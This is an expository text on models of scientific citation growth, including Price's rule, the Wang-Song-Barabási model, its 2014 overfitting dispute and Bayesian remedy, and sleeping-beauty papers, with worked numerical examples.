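For a paper that appeared when there were n papers, the solution is

c = c₀ × ((N/n)^a − 1), where a = m/(m + c₀)

Ignoring chance, only papers that appeared early enough have more than c citations, and their share of the literature is

(1 + c/c₀)^−(1 + c₀/m)

For large c, this share falls as a power of c, much more slowly than the tail of a bell curve does. If m and c₀ are both 10, the average paper has 10 citations and the median paper about 4. The top 1% have more than 90 each and account for 19% of all citations. Wang and Barabási report that many measured distributions have roughly the slope the rule predicts when c₀ equals m. But as with Redner's data, lasting differences in usefulness could produce the same pattern.

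### Why the oldest papers win

In the formula for c, papers differ only in n, the number of papers that came before them. In the example above, the first 10% of papers average 53 citations and the next 10% average 16. The physicist Mark Newman calculated the size of this effect and compared it with data from several fields in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008). *The Science of Impact*, in Wang and Barabási's book, reports that in network science, which began in the late 1990s, the first 10% of papers averaged 101 citations and the next 10% averaged 26. The ratio is 3.9, close to the 3.3 in the example, and the first group's extra time to collect citations was too short to explain the difference.

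*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) uses an older model by Herbert Simon, which has a similar rule, to study the first paper in a field. It compares a 1999 paper by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert on scale-free networks with 692 later papers that have that phrase in their titles. The first paper had 9.8 times as many citations as the trend among the others would suggest, and the model predicted about 9.5 times. But later authors may also cite the first paper in a field simply to give credit, since it introduces the field's problems and vocabulary.

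Price's rule is of little use for forecasting single papers. At publication, it gives the same forecast to any two papers from the same field and month, regardless of their content. Once citations arrive, it multiplies every paper's c + c₀ by the same factor, which is almost the same as the growth-factor method. Newman's *Prediction of highly cited papers* (2013) uses the rule indirectly, computing a z-score for how many standard deviations a paper's citation count is above the count expected for its date. Newman conjectured that recent papers with high z-scores would later be highly cited, even if their counts were still modest.

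Over a longer period, the rule's predictions are wrong. It implies that the oldest papers tend to be the most cited, but *Physical Review* began in 1893 and its most cited paper in Redner's count dates from 1965. If the literature keeps growing by a fixed percentage, the rule also implies that every paper gets more citations each year than the year before. Citations to a typical paper actually peak two or three years after publication and then decline.

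### Fitness and ageing

Two additions deal with these failures. In 2001, Ginestra Bianconi and Barabási gave each paper i a fitness ηᵢ and made its chance of a citation proportional to ηᵢ × cᵢ. A late paper can then overtake older ones if its fitness is high enough. *The Science of Impact* gives the example of the 1957 paper on the theory of superconductivity by John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, which came late to its field and soon became the one everyone cited.

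Fitness alone still lets every paper's citations grow without limit, so a model also needs ageing. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact*, measured ageing by looking at papers that had all reached the same number of citations, such as 20, and recording how old they were when the next citation came. Because the papers had equal counts, cumulative advantage could not account for the differences. The ages followed a log-normal curve:

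g(t) = exp(−(ln t − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (σt√(2π))

Here t is the time since publication, μ sets when the curve peaks and σ sets how widely it spreads. A log-normal curve rises quickly and falls slowly, so old papers still receive a few citations.

Researchers have not settled on this shape. According to *The Science of Impact*, a review of more than 20 studies found that an exponential curve best described the ages of the papers that authors cite, but a later analysis found that a log-normal curve, which falls faster for very old papers, fit better. The choice makes little difference in the first few years, when most citations arrive, but it matters for a thirty-year forecast.

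### Deriving the WSB formula

The WSB model combines cumulative advantage, fitness and ageing. A paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to

η × c × g(t)

The next step is to turn this chance into a citation rate. Let the number of papers N grow exponentially at a rate β, so that βN new papers appear each year with mβN references between them. If S is the sum of η × c × g(t) over all existing papers, a single paper gains

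dc/dt = mβN × ηcg(t) / S

citations a year. Now assume that S grows in proportion to the literature, so that S = mAN for some constant A. Then N and m cancel:

dc/dt = λcg(t), where λ = βη/A

The model's parameter λ, called relative fitness, depends on the paper's own η, how fast the literature is growing and the competition from other papers.

Jin-Li Guo and Qi Suo found a mistake here. A new paper's citation count, c, is 0, so its citation rate is also 0 and it never gets any citations. In *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"* (2014), they worked through the equations in the supplement to the 2013 article and concluded that the model, solved correctly, gives every paper an ultimate citation count of zero.

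They are right about the equation as written, but the remedy is the head start that Price had already used. If c + m replaces c, the equation becomes

dc/dt = λ(c + m)g(t)

Dividing both sides by c + m and integrating from publication, when c is 0, gives

ln((c + m)/m) = λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Rearranging gives exactly the published formula:

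c(t) = m × (exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Differentiating this formula gives back the equation with c + m, which confirms that the formula describes a sensible model, though it differs slightly from the one in the text. *Long term citation model* (2022), a research note, also includes a head start in the equation and follows a later study that repaired the derivation.

The repair requires the head start to equal m, which the original derivation doesn't show. Wang and colleagues set m to 30, roughly the number of references in a paper. In the copying model, this would mean authors copy half their references. But Wang and Barabási cite an estimate of about 7 for the head start. The difference is large for papers with few citations. Going from 5 citations to 10 raises the citation rate by 14% with a head start of 30 and by 42% with a head start of 7. With m at 30, cumulative advantage is therefore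 quite weak until a paper has a few dozen citations.

Wang and colleagues report that their results do not depend on the choice of m. This is plausible for the quality of the fit, because a different λ can compensate for a different m, but for the same reason one can't compare values of λ from analyses that used different values of m.

The assumption that S grows in step with N is also open to doubt. It is reasonable when the literature grows steadily and the mix of strong and weak papers stays the same, but it fails when one field suddenly booms, because papers in that field then share many more references than before.

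### A worked example

Wang and colleagues fitted the formula to one *Physical Review* paper and found λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. As t grows, Φ approaches 1, so the ultimate count, the total over the paper's whole lifetime, is

m(exp(λ) − 1) = 30 × (exp(2.87) − 1) ≈ 499

The timing parameters μ and σ don't affect this total. According to the model, two papers with the same λ will end up with the same number of citations, even if one attracts attention more slowly.

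The parameter μ determines the impact time, exp(μ), at which Φ reaches one half. For μ = 7.38, this is about 1,604, which makes no sense in years, so the unit must be days and the impact time is 4.4 years. Measuring time in years would give μ = 1.48 for the same curve.

Wang and colleagues describe the impact time as the time a paper needs to collect the bulk of its citations, but this is misleading for highly cited papers. After 4.4 years, the formula gives 30 × (exp(1.435) − 1), or about 96 citations, less than a fifth of the final 499. The paper needs about 11 years to reach half, because Φ measures how much of the ageing curve has passed, and the later part of the curve brings more citations as earlier ones attract new ones.

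Cumulative advantage also delays the peak in the citation rate. This paper's ageing curve peaks about one year after publication, but its citation rate keeps rising until about year four because its growing citation count raises the rate faster than ageing lowers it.

Without cumulative advantage, the citation rate is λmg(t) and the total is only mλ, or 86 citations. The two versions of the model differ little for papers with low fitness. At λ = 0.25, the full model predicts 8.5 citations and the reduced model predicts 7.5. Wang and colleagues found that the reduced model worked for little-cited papers but failed for those with moderate or high counts, even when they fitted it separately. They therefore estimated that cumulative advantage begins to matter at about 8.5 citations, close to the earlier estimate of 7.

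### Fitting histories that are already known

The main dataset contained 463,348 papers that the *Physical Review* journals published between 1893 and 2010. If the formula is right, rescaling each paper's time to (ln t − μ)/σ and its citations to ln(1 + c/m)/λ should make every citation history follow the same curve, Φ. Wang and colleagues tested this on 7,775 papers from 1950 to 1980 with more than 30 citations in their first 30 years. The histories had looked very different, but after rescaling they fell close to a single curve. The same happened with 842 papers that *Science* published in 1990 and with papers from eleven other prominent journals.

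The result is less impressive than it looks, because each paper has its own λ, μ and σ, so the 7,775 papers required more than 23,000 fitted numbers. Most cumulative citation curves rise and then flatten, and adjusting three numbers per curve is enough to bring many of them close together. Selecting better-cited papers also helped, since most papers in these journals have far fewer than 30 citations. *Long term citation model* warns that the formula tends to overfit papers with few citations, fitting random variation in their records as well as the underlying trend.

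A comparison with other curves is more informative. Wang and colleagues fitted three established growth models to the same papers:

| Model | Growth rate dc/dt | Original use |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | rc(1 − c/c∞) | Growth that slows as it nears a limit |
| Bass | (p + qc/c∞)(c∞ − c) | Sales of new products |
| Gompertz | qc × ln(c∞/c) | Human mortality |

In each formula, c∞ is the final count, and r, p and q are fitted numbers. These models have three adjustable numbers per paper, as the WSB model does, but the WSB model still fitted most papers best. In the logistic model, citations fall as quickly as they rose, while real citations fall more slowly. In all three alternative models, an old paper's yearly citations eventually shrink by a constant percentage. With the WSB model's log-normal ageing, the percentage decline gets smaller over time, which leaves more citations for later decades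 and fits the physics papers better.

Wang and colleagues also used the model to argue that a paper's fitness matters more than its journal in the long run. They chose papers with fitness λ close to 1 from *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*, whose impact factors were about 34, 10 and 3. The *Cell* papers were ahead after two to four years, but by year 20 the three groups had similar citation counts, approaching the predicted total of 51.5. By contrast, the counts of papers chosen for having between 5 and 9 citations after two years spread out over time.

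This comparison is unfair. The two-year count used only what was known after two years, whereas λ seems to have come from the papers' full citation histories. If so, the selection used later citations to pick papers with similar totals, which makes their agreement at year 20 almost automatic.

Separating a paper's total citations from their timing can still help describe the past. Between 1998 and 2006, the impact factor of *Cell* fell from 38.7 to around 30, while that of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 28.7 to about 50. The fitted model suggests that papers in *Cell* were collecting citations more slowly but would eventually collect more of them. From 1996 to 2005, their average ultimate count rose from 366 to 573 and their impact time from 2.4 to 4 years, so more of their citations fell outside the two-year window that the impact factor covers. The figure of 573 is partly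 a forecast, since papers from 2005 were at most eight years old when the article appeared.

### Whether fitness explains anything

The formula for the ultimate count can also be solved for a paper's fitness, λ. If a paper ends up with 499 citations, its λ must be ln(1 + 499/30), or 2.87. Saying that the paper got 499 citations because its fitness was 2.87 only restates the count on another scale. Wang and colleagues openly define fitness as a measure of the community's response and say that they want to avoid judging a paper's intrinsic value.

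*The Science of Impact* defines fitness as a paper's inherent ability to acquire citations, but includes the journal and the size of the audience among its sources. A paper could therefore have high fitness because it is excellent, appeared in a famous journal or describes a method many people need.

It could also mean that the paper was lucky. If citations arrive at random at the rate that the repaired equation gives, papers with the same λ, μ and σ will have different totals, because a few chance citations early on lead to more later. For the example paper, the standard deviation would be about 94 citations around the mean of 499, or about 190 with a head start of 7 and the same mean. A fitted λ includes the effect of this luck, which then looks like a property of the paper.

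Fitness, λ, could still be useful for forecasting if it stays the same over a paper's lifetime. If the λ estimated from a paper's first ten years matched the λ from its next twenty, it would capture something lasting, even if nobody knew what. A single fit to the paper's whole citation history can't show whether the two match.

One way to make fitness explain more is to measure it without using the paper's own citations. Ke (2012), in *A Fitness Model for Scholarly Impact Analysis*, did this for 613 papers on information visualisation published between 1974 and 2004. Ke built fitness from the authors' earlier citations, the average earlier citations of papers in the same venue and the earlier citations of the works in the reference list. The model multiplies these together, each raised to a fitted power, along with a power of the paper's age. Taking logarithms turns it into an ordinary regression:

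ln(citations) = constant + Σ(weight × ln(factor)) + β × ln(age) + remainder

In this equation, β is the fitted weight of age. Age and all three factors had positive and statistically significant effects. Ke suggests that the remainder could measure a paper's own merit if the model included every outside influence. In practice, the remainder also contains luck and everything Ke did not measure, such as the topic's popularity. The approach is similar to the feature-based forecasts made at publication, and in both it is hard to separate reputation from ability.

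### Forecasting thirty years ahead

Wang and colleagues forecast a paper's citations by fitting λ, μ and σ to its first five or ten years and extending the curve to year 30. Since early counts are noisy, they also calculated a range around the most likely path. They tested the method on 4,492 *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s that had at least ten citations in their first five years.

The main result is that 93.5% of these papers were within the predicted range at year 30. The article's text gives this figure for forecasts based on five years of data, but the caption to the corresponding graph gives it for ten years of data and a range of two standard deviations on either side. If the caption is right, the forecast covered 20 years rather than the "25 years into the future" described in the text.

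In either case, the share of papers within the range is not very informative unless we also know how wide the range is. If errors follow a bell curve and the standard deviation is right, about 95% of outcomes should fall within two standard deviations of the prediction, so 93.5% suggests that Wang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty fairly well. But a range from 50 to 2,000 citations could also contain the outcome 93.5% of the time, and it would be almost useless to a hiring committee.

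Wide ranges are hard to avoid because different values of λ, μ and σ can give nearly the same citation counts in the early years. The table compares the example paper with an invented one that has λ = 4, σ = 1.42 and an impact time of 7.3 years.

| Years after publication | Example paper | Invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 33 | 32 |
| 3 | 58 | 57 |
| 4 | 85 | 85 |
| 5 | 113 | 115 |
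| 10 | 231 | 284 |
| 30 | 422 | 833 |
| Ultimate count | 499 | 1,608 |

For five years, the two papers are never more than three citations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. By year 30, one has twice as many citations as the other. After five years, both curves would fit the data very well, so anyone fitting the formula would have almost no basis for choosing between them. Ten years of data would help, because the gap by then is more than 50 citations. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the longer training period narrowed the ranges and made the forecasts visibly more accurate.

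The logistic, Bass and Gompertz models did much worse in the same test. With ten years of training, more than half of the papers had year-30 citation counts over two standard deviations above these models' forecasts, compared with 6.5% of papers outside the range for the WSB model. The cause is again the thin tails of the three curves, which leave too few citations for the later decades. The article did not compare its forecasts with the growth-factor method, even though that method needs no theory and only one fitted number for a whole group of papers. A replication attempt, *Comment on “Quantifying long-term scientific impact”* (2014), soon disputed the accuracy of the WSB model's forecasts.

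Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't anticipate events outside a paper's own history. It gives each paper a single ageing curve, which can't restart when such events revive interest in the work. Citations to old work on superconductivity rose again after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. A 1959 paper on random networks by Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, a sleeping beauty, began to be cited much more often four decades later, when network science emerged.

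Some later models change the rule for cumulative advantage. In *Recency predicts bursts* (2019), new citations depend only on the number of recent citations rather than the total. This builds in a kind of ageing, because a paper or an author that stops attracting citations also loses the advantage from earlier ones. The model describes citation patterns well in data on 577,870 physics papers, but reproducing a distribution is easier than forecasting one paper's count.

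Other researchers kept the WSB rule but changed how they fit it. They treat citations as random events whose rate follows the repaired equation, and look for the parameters that make the observed citation dates most likely. Unlike fitting a curve to yearly totals, this method accounts for the uncertainty that comes from having only a few citations. They can also use other papers to form a prior, a statement of which parameter values are plausible before seeing the paper's own record. The prior pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values, most strongly for papers with few citations. The reinforced Poisson process of 2014 uses this approach.

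## When a fitted curve misleads: the dispute over the 2013 model

The WSB model fits three numbers to each paper, and after five years a forecaster has only five yearly counts to fit them to. In July 2014, *Science* published a dispute over what this does to the forecasts. Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks (2014) had repeated the 2013 analysis and reported the result in a comment. It has the same title as Guo and Suo's comment but concerns the forecasts instead of the derivation. (Jian Wang is not the Dashun Wang who led the original study.)

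For 14.75% of the papers, the fit gave a μ above 5 and a λ above 10. These limits make sense only if time is measured in years. A μ of 5 then means an implausible impact time of 148 years, whereas in days it would mean about five months, which is short but plausible. A λ of 10 is even less plausible, because the formula then gives an ultimate count of about 660,000 citations, roughly a seventh of the 4.7 million that all the *Physical Review* papers together had by 2009.

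The errors on these papers were very large. Wang, Mei and Hicks found that, overall, the model did worse than a naive baseline that uses a paper's short-term citations as the forecast of its long-term citations.

In *Response to Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2014) blamed the errors on overfitting and argued that standard regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values during fitting, would prevent them. They also said that the model can identify the papers at risk of these errors, and that it beats the naive baseline with or without regularisation.

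### Three curves through the same five years

Overfitting can also occur when a paper has an ordinary number of citations. The table shows cumulative citation counts for three invented papers, calculated from the WSB formula with m = 30 and time in years. Paper C has the λ and μ values that Wang, Mei and Hicks used as their cutoff.

| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1 | 3 | 10 |
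| μ | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| σ | 1 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Year 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Year 2 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Year 3 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Year 4 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Year 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Year 10 | 44 | 59 | 73 |
| Year 30 | 51 | 141 | 322 |
| Ultimate count | 52 | 573 | about 660,000 |

All three papers have 32 citations after five years, but for different reasons. Paper A has low fitness and ages quickly, so it has already passed 73% of its ageing curve. Papers B and C have high fitness but have passed only 24% and 7% of their curves, so most of their citations are still to come.

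The three papers differ visibly only in their yearly citations, which fall after the second year for paper A, stay nearly level for paper B and rise slowly for paper C. Chance can easily hide this difference. Suppose citations arrive at random around each curve. A paper that gets 5, 9, 8, 6 and 5 citations in its first five years is about twice as likely to come from curve A as from curve B. With 7, 7, 6, 6 and 6 citations, it is about twice as likely to come from curve B. The two records differ by no more than two citations in any year, yet the better-fitting curve predicts 51 citations for the first and 141 for the second.

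The fitting procedure picks whichever of these curves fits best, even if others fit almost as well. It can also pick a λ of 10, which implies 660,000 citations, because nothing in it rules out a total that no physics paper has ever reached.

### Treating citations as random events

*Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2014) described the overfitting and a remedy for it. The manuscript is dated six months before the exchange in *Science*, and the four researchers who wrote it also signed the response.

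A Poisson process produces events at random at a given rate. In a reinforced Poisson process, each event raises the rate of later ones, which is how cumulative advantage enters the model. For a paper with n citations so far, the citation rate at time t is

rate = λ × g(t) × (m + n)

This is the repaired WSB equation, with g(t) as the ageing curve and m as the head start.

Let G(t) be the share of the ageing curve that has passed by time t. At the forecast date T, the paper has n citations, which arrived at times t₁ to tₙ. For a given μ and σ, the most likely fitness is

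λ = n / X, where X = (m + n) × G(T) − Σ G(tᵢ)

X measures the paper's exposure, or how much opportunity it has had to collect citations. A given period adds more to X when the ageing curve is high and when the paper already has many citations. If papers A, B and C follow their curves exactly, X is about 32, 11 and 3. Each paper has 32 citations, so dividing 32 by X gives their fitness values of 1, 3 and 10.

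The forecast for a later time t continues from the present count:

c(t) = (m + n) × exp(λY) − m, where Y = G(t) − G(T)

Y is the share of the ageing curve between the forecast date and the horizon. Because λ is in the exponent, the forecast magnifies any error in it. If a paper has no citations yet, its estimated λ is 0, so the model forecasts that it will never receive any.

### Adding a prior

Shen and colleagues deal with both problems by assuming that the fitness values of all papers in a collection follow a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that covers only positive numbers. Its density is proportional to

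λ^(α−1) × exp(−βλ)

with a mean of α/β. They choose the α and β that make the early citation records of the whole collection most likely. For papers that *Physical Review* published in the 1960s, Shen and colleagues found α = 5.322 and β = 6.796, which gives a mean fitness of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.34.

Combining this prior with a paper's own record gives another gamma distribution, the posterior, with an average fitness of

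λ = (α + n) / (β + X)

This has the same effect as giving every paper about five extra citations and about seven extra units of exposure. An uncited paper no longer gets a forecast of zero, and a high λ based on very little exposure falls sharply.

Averaging the forecast over the posterior gives the expected count:

expected c(t) = (m + n) × ((β + X) / (β + X − Y))^(α+n) − m

The table applies this to the three papers after five years, leaving each paper's μ and σ unchanged.

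| | Year 30, no prior | Year 30, with prior | Ultimate, no prior | Ultimate, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 51 | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Paper B | 141 | 99 | 573 | 296 |
| Paper C | 322 | 90 | about 660,000 | about 2,300 |

The prior hardly changes the sensible forecast and makes the others much less absurd. The full method does better than the table suggests, because Shen and colleagues also use the prior when they choose μ and σ. Curves B and C can fit 32 citations only with a fitness that is very unlikely under the prior. With this prior, the record is about 200 times as likely under paper A's timing as under paper B's, so the factor of two that chance can produce in either direction no longer determines the forecast.

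The prior makes forecasts too low for papers that really are exceptional. The *Physical Review* paper that Dashun Wang and colleagues used as their example in 2013 had a λ of 2.87, a fitness that fewer than one paper in 20,000 would reach under the prior for the 1960s. If its citations followed the fitted curve exactly, the prior would lower the five-year forecast of its year-30 count from 422 to about 371, even with the right μ and σ. This error is modest compared with those the prior prevents, but it affects the papers that many users most want to find.

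### When the expected count is infinite

The posterior formula fails if Y is at least β + X. The expected count averages the forecasts from all possible values of λ, weighted by their probability. As λ grows, its probability shrinks roughly as exp(−(β + X)λ), while the forecast grows as exp(Yλ). Once Y reaches β + X, the forecast grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks, so the average is infinite.

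Shen and colleagues also give the variance of the forecast:

variance = (m + n)² × [((β + X) / (β + X − 2Y))^(α+n) − ((β + X) / (β + X − Y))^(2(α+n))]

Calculating a variance means squaring the forecasts, so it becomes infinite sooner, when 2Y reaches β + X.

Y is a share of the ageing curve and can't exceed 1, so the expected count and the variance always stay finite when β is 6.8. Both can become infinite if the prior is very weak. For example, a paper with 12 citations might have a fitted μ so large that X is only 0.8. Its λ without a prior is then 15. If β is close to 0, the variance is infinite for any horizon at which Y is above 0.4, and the expected count is infinite once Y is above 0.8. The 1960s prior lowers the estimate of λ to 2.3 and keeps both finite.

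A very strong prior has the opposite effect. Shen and colleagues point out that as β grows with α held fixed, the estimated fitness approaches zero and the forecast approaches the present count. The naive baseline that Wang, Mei and Hicks preferred is therefore one extreme of this formula, and a fit without a prior is close to the other. The early records of other papers can be used to choose a point between them.

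The formula's variance is finite but much too small, because it covers uncertainty about λ but treats μ and σ as known and leaves out the luck of future citations. For paper A after five years, it gives a standard deviation of about 3 citations around a forecast of 50. Luck alone would add a standard deviation of about 5. The uncertainty about timing is much larger, since curve B fits almost as well when no prior is used and gives a forecast of 141. A hiring committee that relied on this formula would be far too confident in the forecast.

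### The tests on physics papers

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 3,242 papers from *Physical Review* in the 1960s, 2,017 from *Physical Review Letters* in the 1970s and 3,732 from *Physical Review B* in the 1980s. They fitted it to each paper's first ten years of citations and forecast the paper's citation count for each of the next twenty years, or the next ten for the 1980s papers.

Shen and colleagues measured the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each paper's error by its actual citation count and averages the results. They also measured the share of forecasts within 10% of the actual count. The method with a prior did best on both measures in all three collections. It beat a linear forecast from earlier counts and the growth-factor method of Szabo and Huberman. The 2013 article did not include this comparison. Shen and colleagues trained the two competing methods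 on the later citations of other papers from the same period, which gave those methods an unfair advantage because a real forecaster would not have had that data.

Without the prior, the model predicted citation counts to within 10% for more papers than these rival methods did, but its mean percentage error was unimpressive. Shen and colleagues attribute this to large errors on a few papers, so their results support part of the criticism in *Science*.

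A handful is far fewer than 14.75%, but the tests included only papers with ten years of data and more than ten citations in their first five years. Most papers in these journals never reach ten citations, so the tests left out the hardest cases, where a prior matters most.

Shen and colleagues also report errors for papers in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, averaged over the first ten years after the training period:

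| Decade of publication | Average fitness in the prior | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.04 | 7.5% |
| 1960s | 1.07 | 8.4% |
| 1970s | 1.25 | 11.1% |
| 1980s | 1.99 | 12.0% |

They explain the rising error by growing inequality between papers. That may be right, but average fitness also nearly doubled. At year ten, a paper with higher fitness usually has a larger share of its citations still to come, which leaves more room for error in a forecast made then.

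The errors look small partly because the task is much easier than forecasting year 30 from year five. By year ten, an ordinary paper has most of its citations. For paper A, a baseline that assumes no new citations after year ten would have an average error of 8% over the following ten years, close to the 7.8% that the method with a prior achieved on the *Physical Review* papers. Those papers probably age more slowly than paper A, so the baseline would do worse on them. But the published comparison leaves it out, even though the dispute centres on it.

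Lowering the head start m from 50 to 10 reduced the error only slightly, from 7.85% to 7.62%. Shen and colleagues take this as confirmation that cumulative advantage is crucial to the model, but so small a difference is weak evidence for that.

### Mean or median error

According to Hou and colleagues, the critics also used the mean absolute percentage error, which penalises high forecasts much more than low ones. Forecasting 141 citations for a paper that gets 51 is an error of 176%, while forecasting 51 for a paper that gets 141 is an error of 64%, although both forecasts are wrong by the same factor. The naive baseline can never be too high, so its error stays below 100%, whereas the WSB model's error on a single paper has no upper limit.

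Suppose a hundred papers all follow curve A, and a forecaster fits the model to their first five years. For 85 of them, the forecast is within 20% of the year-30 count, but the forecaster mistakes the other 15 for paper C and forecasts 533% too high. The naive baseline forecasts 32 for every paper and is 37% too low each time.

| Measure | Fitted model | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean percentage error | 97% | 37% |
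| Median percentage error | 20% | 37% |
| Papers with the smaller error | 85 | 15 |

The critics look right when the forecasts are judged by the mean, but Dashun Wang and colleagues look right when the median or a count of papers is used. Their 2013 article compared the models mainly by quartiles and by the share of papers within the predicted range, and neither measure shows how wrong the worst forecasts are. A wide range can contain the true citation count even when the central forecast is absurd, so the figures of 93.5% of papers within the range and 14.75% with implausible parameters can both be correct.

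Which measure matters depends on how the forecasts will be used. A funder adding up forecasts for a hundred papers can't ignore the 15 bad ones, because a single forecast in the hundreds of thousands would make up most of the total. A reader who wants a rough idea of one paper's prospects might accept an 85% chance of a good forecast.

A forecaster can reject the bad fits, because a λ above 10 is visible on the forecast date. If the forecaster in the example used the naive baseline for those 15 papers, the mean error would fall from 97% to about 23%, well below the baseline's 37%. This supports the response's point that the model can flag risky papers, but it flags only extreme cases. A cutoff would not catch Paper B, because its λ of 3 is close to the 2.87 of a real and very successful paper.

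Wang, Mei and Hicks therefore showed that the method as published in 2013, with one unregularised curve per paper, is unsafe to use for single papers, and that it should be tested against a naive baseline. They did not show that cumulative advantage, ageing and fitness are the wrong factors, since adding a prior keeps all three and removes most of the problem. Wang and Mei later accepted this, writing with Zhang in *Search for Evergreens in Science* (2017) that the version with a prior fits past citations less closely than the original but predicts better.

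The response correctly identified the cause of the problem and how to fix it. Its claim that the model performs better even without a prior is less certain, because the result depends on the measure and on which papers are tested. The naive baseline is also hard to beat for papers that have already collected most of their citations. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) found that it gave the best forecast for a group containing 36% of their physics papers, while the WSB model did best for the rest.

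## Papers that follow different paths, and why one number is not enough

The best forecasting method differs between groups of papers because they gain citations at different rates over time. Some papers receive most of their citations within two or three years, while others have barely begun to be cited by then. Early on, a forecaster often can't tell which kind a paper is, and a single predicted count doesn't show how far apart the possible outcomes are.

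### Types of citation trajectory

In 2014, Chakraborty, Kumar and colleagues sorted computer-science papers into six types in *Towards a Stratified Learning Approach to Predict Future Citation Counts*. They chose papers with at least ten years of citation history and looked at up to twenty years. They smoothed the yearly counts with a five-year moving average. A high point counted as a peak if it reached at least 75% of the paper's maximum and was more than two years away from any other peak.

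| Type | Yearly citations | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Early peak | Peak within five years, then decline | About a quarter |
| Several peaks | Two or more separate peaks | About a quarter |
| Late peak | Few at first, one peak after at least five years | 3.7% |
| Steady fall | Peak in the year after publication, then decline | 1.6% |
| Steady growth | Still rising at the end of the record | 1.2% |
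| Little cited | Less than one citation a year on average | 44.8% |

Only about a quarter of these papers therefore fit the usual description of a citation history, in which citations rise for two or three years and then decline.

Some papers may have several peaks only by chance. A paper that averages two citations a year gets about ten in a five-year window, with a standard deviation of about three. Swings of a third are therefore normal, and two peaks can easily come within 25% of each other even if interest in the paper never changes.

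The most cited papers often differ from the rest in when their citations arrive, as well as in how many they receive. *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (2025), a study of papers based on space-telescope data, found that citations often start to slow 10 to 15 years after publication, while citations to the most cited papers of all are still accelerating. A forecaster who applies the typical curve to every paper will make the largest errors on the most cited ones.

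### Sleeping beauties

A sleeping beauty is a paper that gets few citations for many years and then a large number. Anthony van Raan coined the term in 2004, but Eugene Garfield, founder of the Science Citation Index, had studied these papers since 1970 as cases of "delayed recognition".

Garfield and van Raan both used fixed cutoffs. Garfield's 1990 rule required at most 10 citations in the first ten years and a tenfold increase by year 20. Van Raan's rule required an average of at most one citation a year during a "deep sleep" and used the number of citations in the four years after it. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, applied both rules to Garfield's 1980 paper on delayed recognition. The paper had 21 citations by 1990, too many for Garfield's rule, but 16 of them were from Garfield himself. Without self-citations, which van Raan excluded, it had 10 citations in its first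 25 years and then 20 between 2007 and 2010, so Mir and Ausloos count it as a sleeping beauty.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the cutoffs with a continuous score, the beauty coefficient B. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its publication year to its citations in its best year. The score adds up how far the actual counts fall below this line:

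B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations and ℓₜ is the height of the line in year t, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. Dividing by cₜ lowers the score of a paper that already had a fair number of citations each year. The table shows the calculation for an invented paper whose best year is year 5.

| Year | Citations | Line | Gap | Gap divided by citations (or by 1) |
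|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to B = 13. The awakening time is the year when the paper's citations are furthest below the line, here year 4. A paper cited most in its publication year scores 0, and one whose early citations lie above the line has a negative score.

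A longer delay and a higher peak both raise B. A paper with no citations until it gets 40 in year 20 scores 380. If it had received two citations in each earlier year, it would score only about 181.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers from Web of Science. They found no gap in the scores between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. How common it looks depends on the cutoff. The top 1% begins at a B of about 33, which a paper can reach by going uncited until it gets eight citations in year 10. The top 1,000 papers, about one in 22,000, begin at about 318. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that although B is calculated without arbitrary cutoffs, users still have to choose one to call a paper a sleeping beauty.

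*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years will later recover and become a "sleeping beauty" at about one in a thousand. Predicting that no such paper will recover would therefore be right 99.9% of the time but miss every sleeping beauty.

A 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces has the highest score in the 2015 study, 11,600. Its citations took off around 2002. Other examples are Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on a method now known as principal component analysis, and the 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete. Eleven of the top 15 papers have awakening times between 1997 and 2007. The growth of the literature probably contributed, because an old paper that stays equally useful gets more citations a year when more authors can cite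 it. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that scores are hard to compare across fields and periods.

But chance and growth alone don't explain the high scores. When Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations in a physics dataset, keeping each paper's total and never letting a paper cite a later one, the highest score was 30, while one real paper in that dataset scored 1,722. A simulation of cumulative advantage also produced a much smaller range of scores than the real data.

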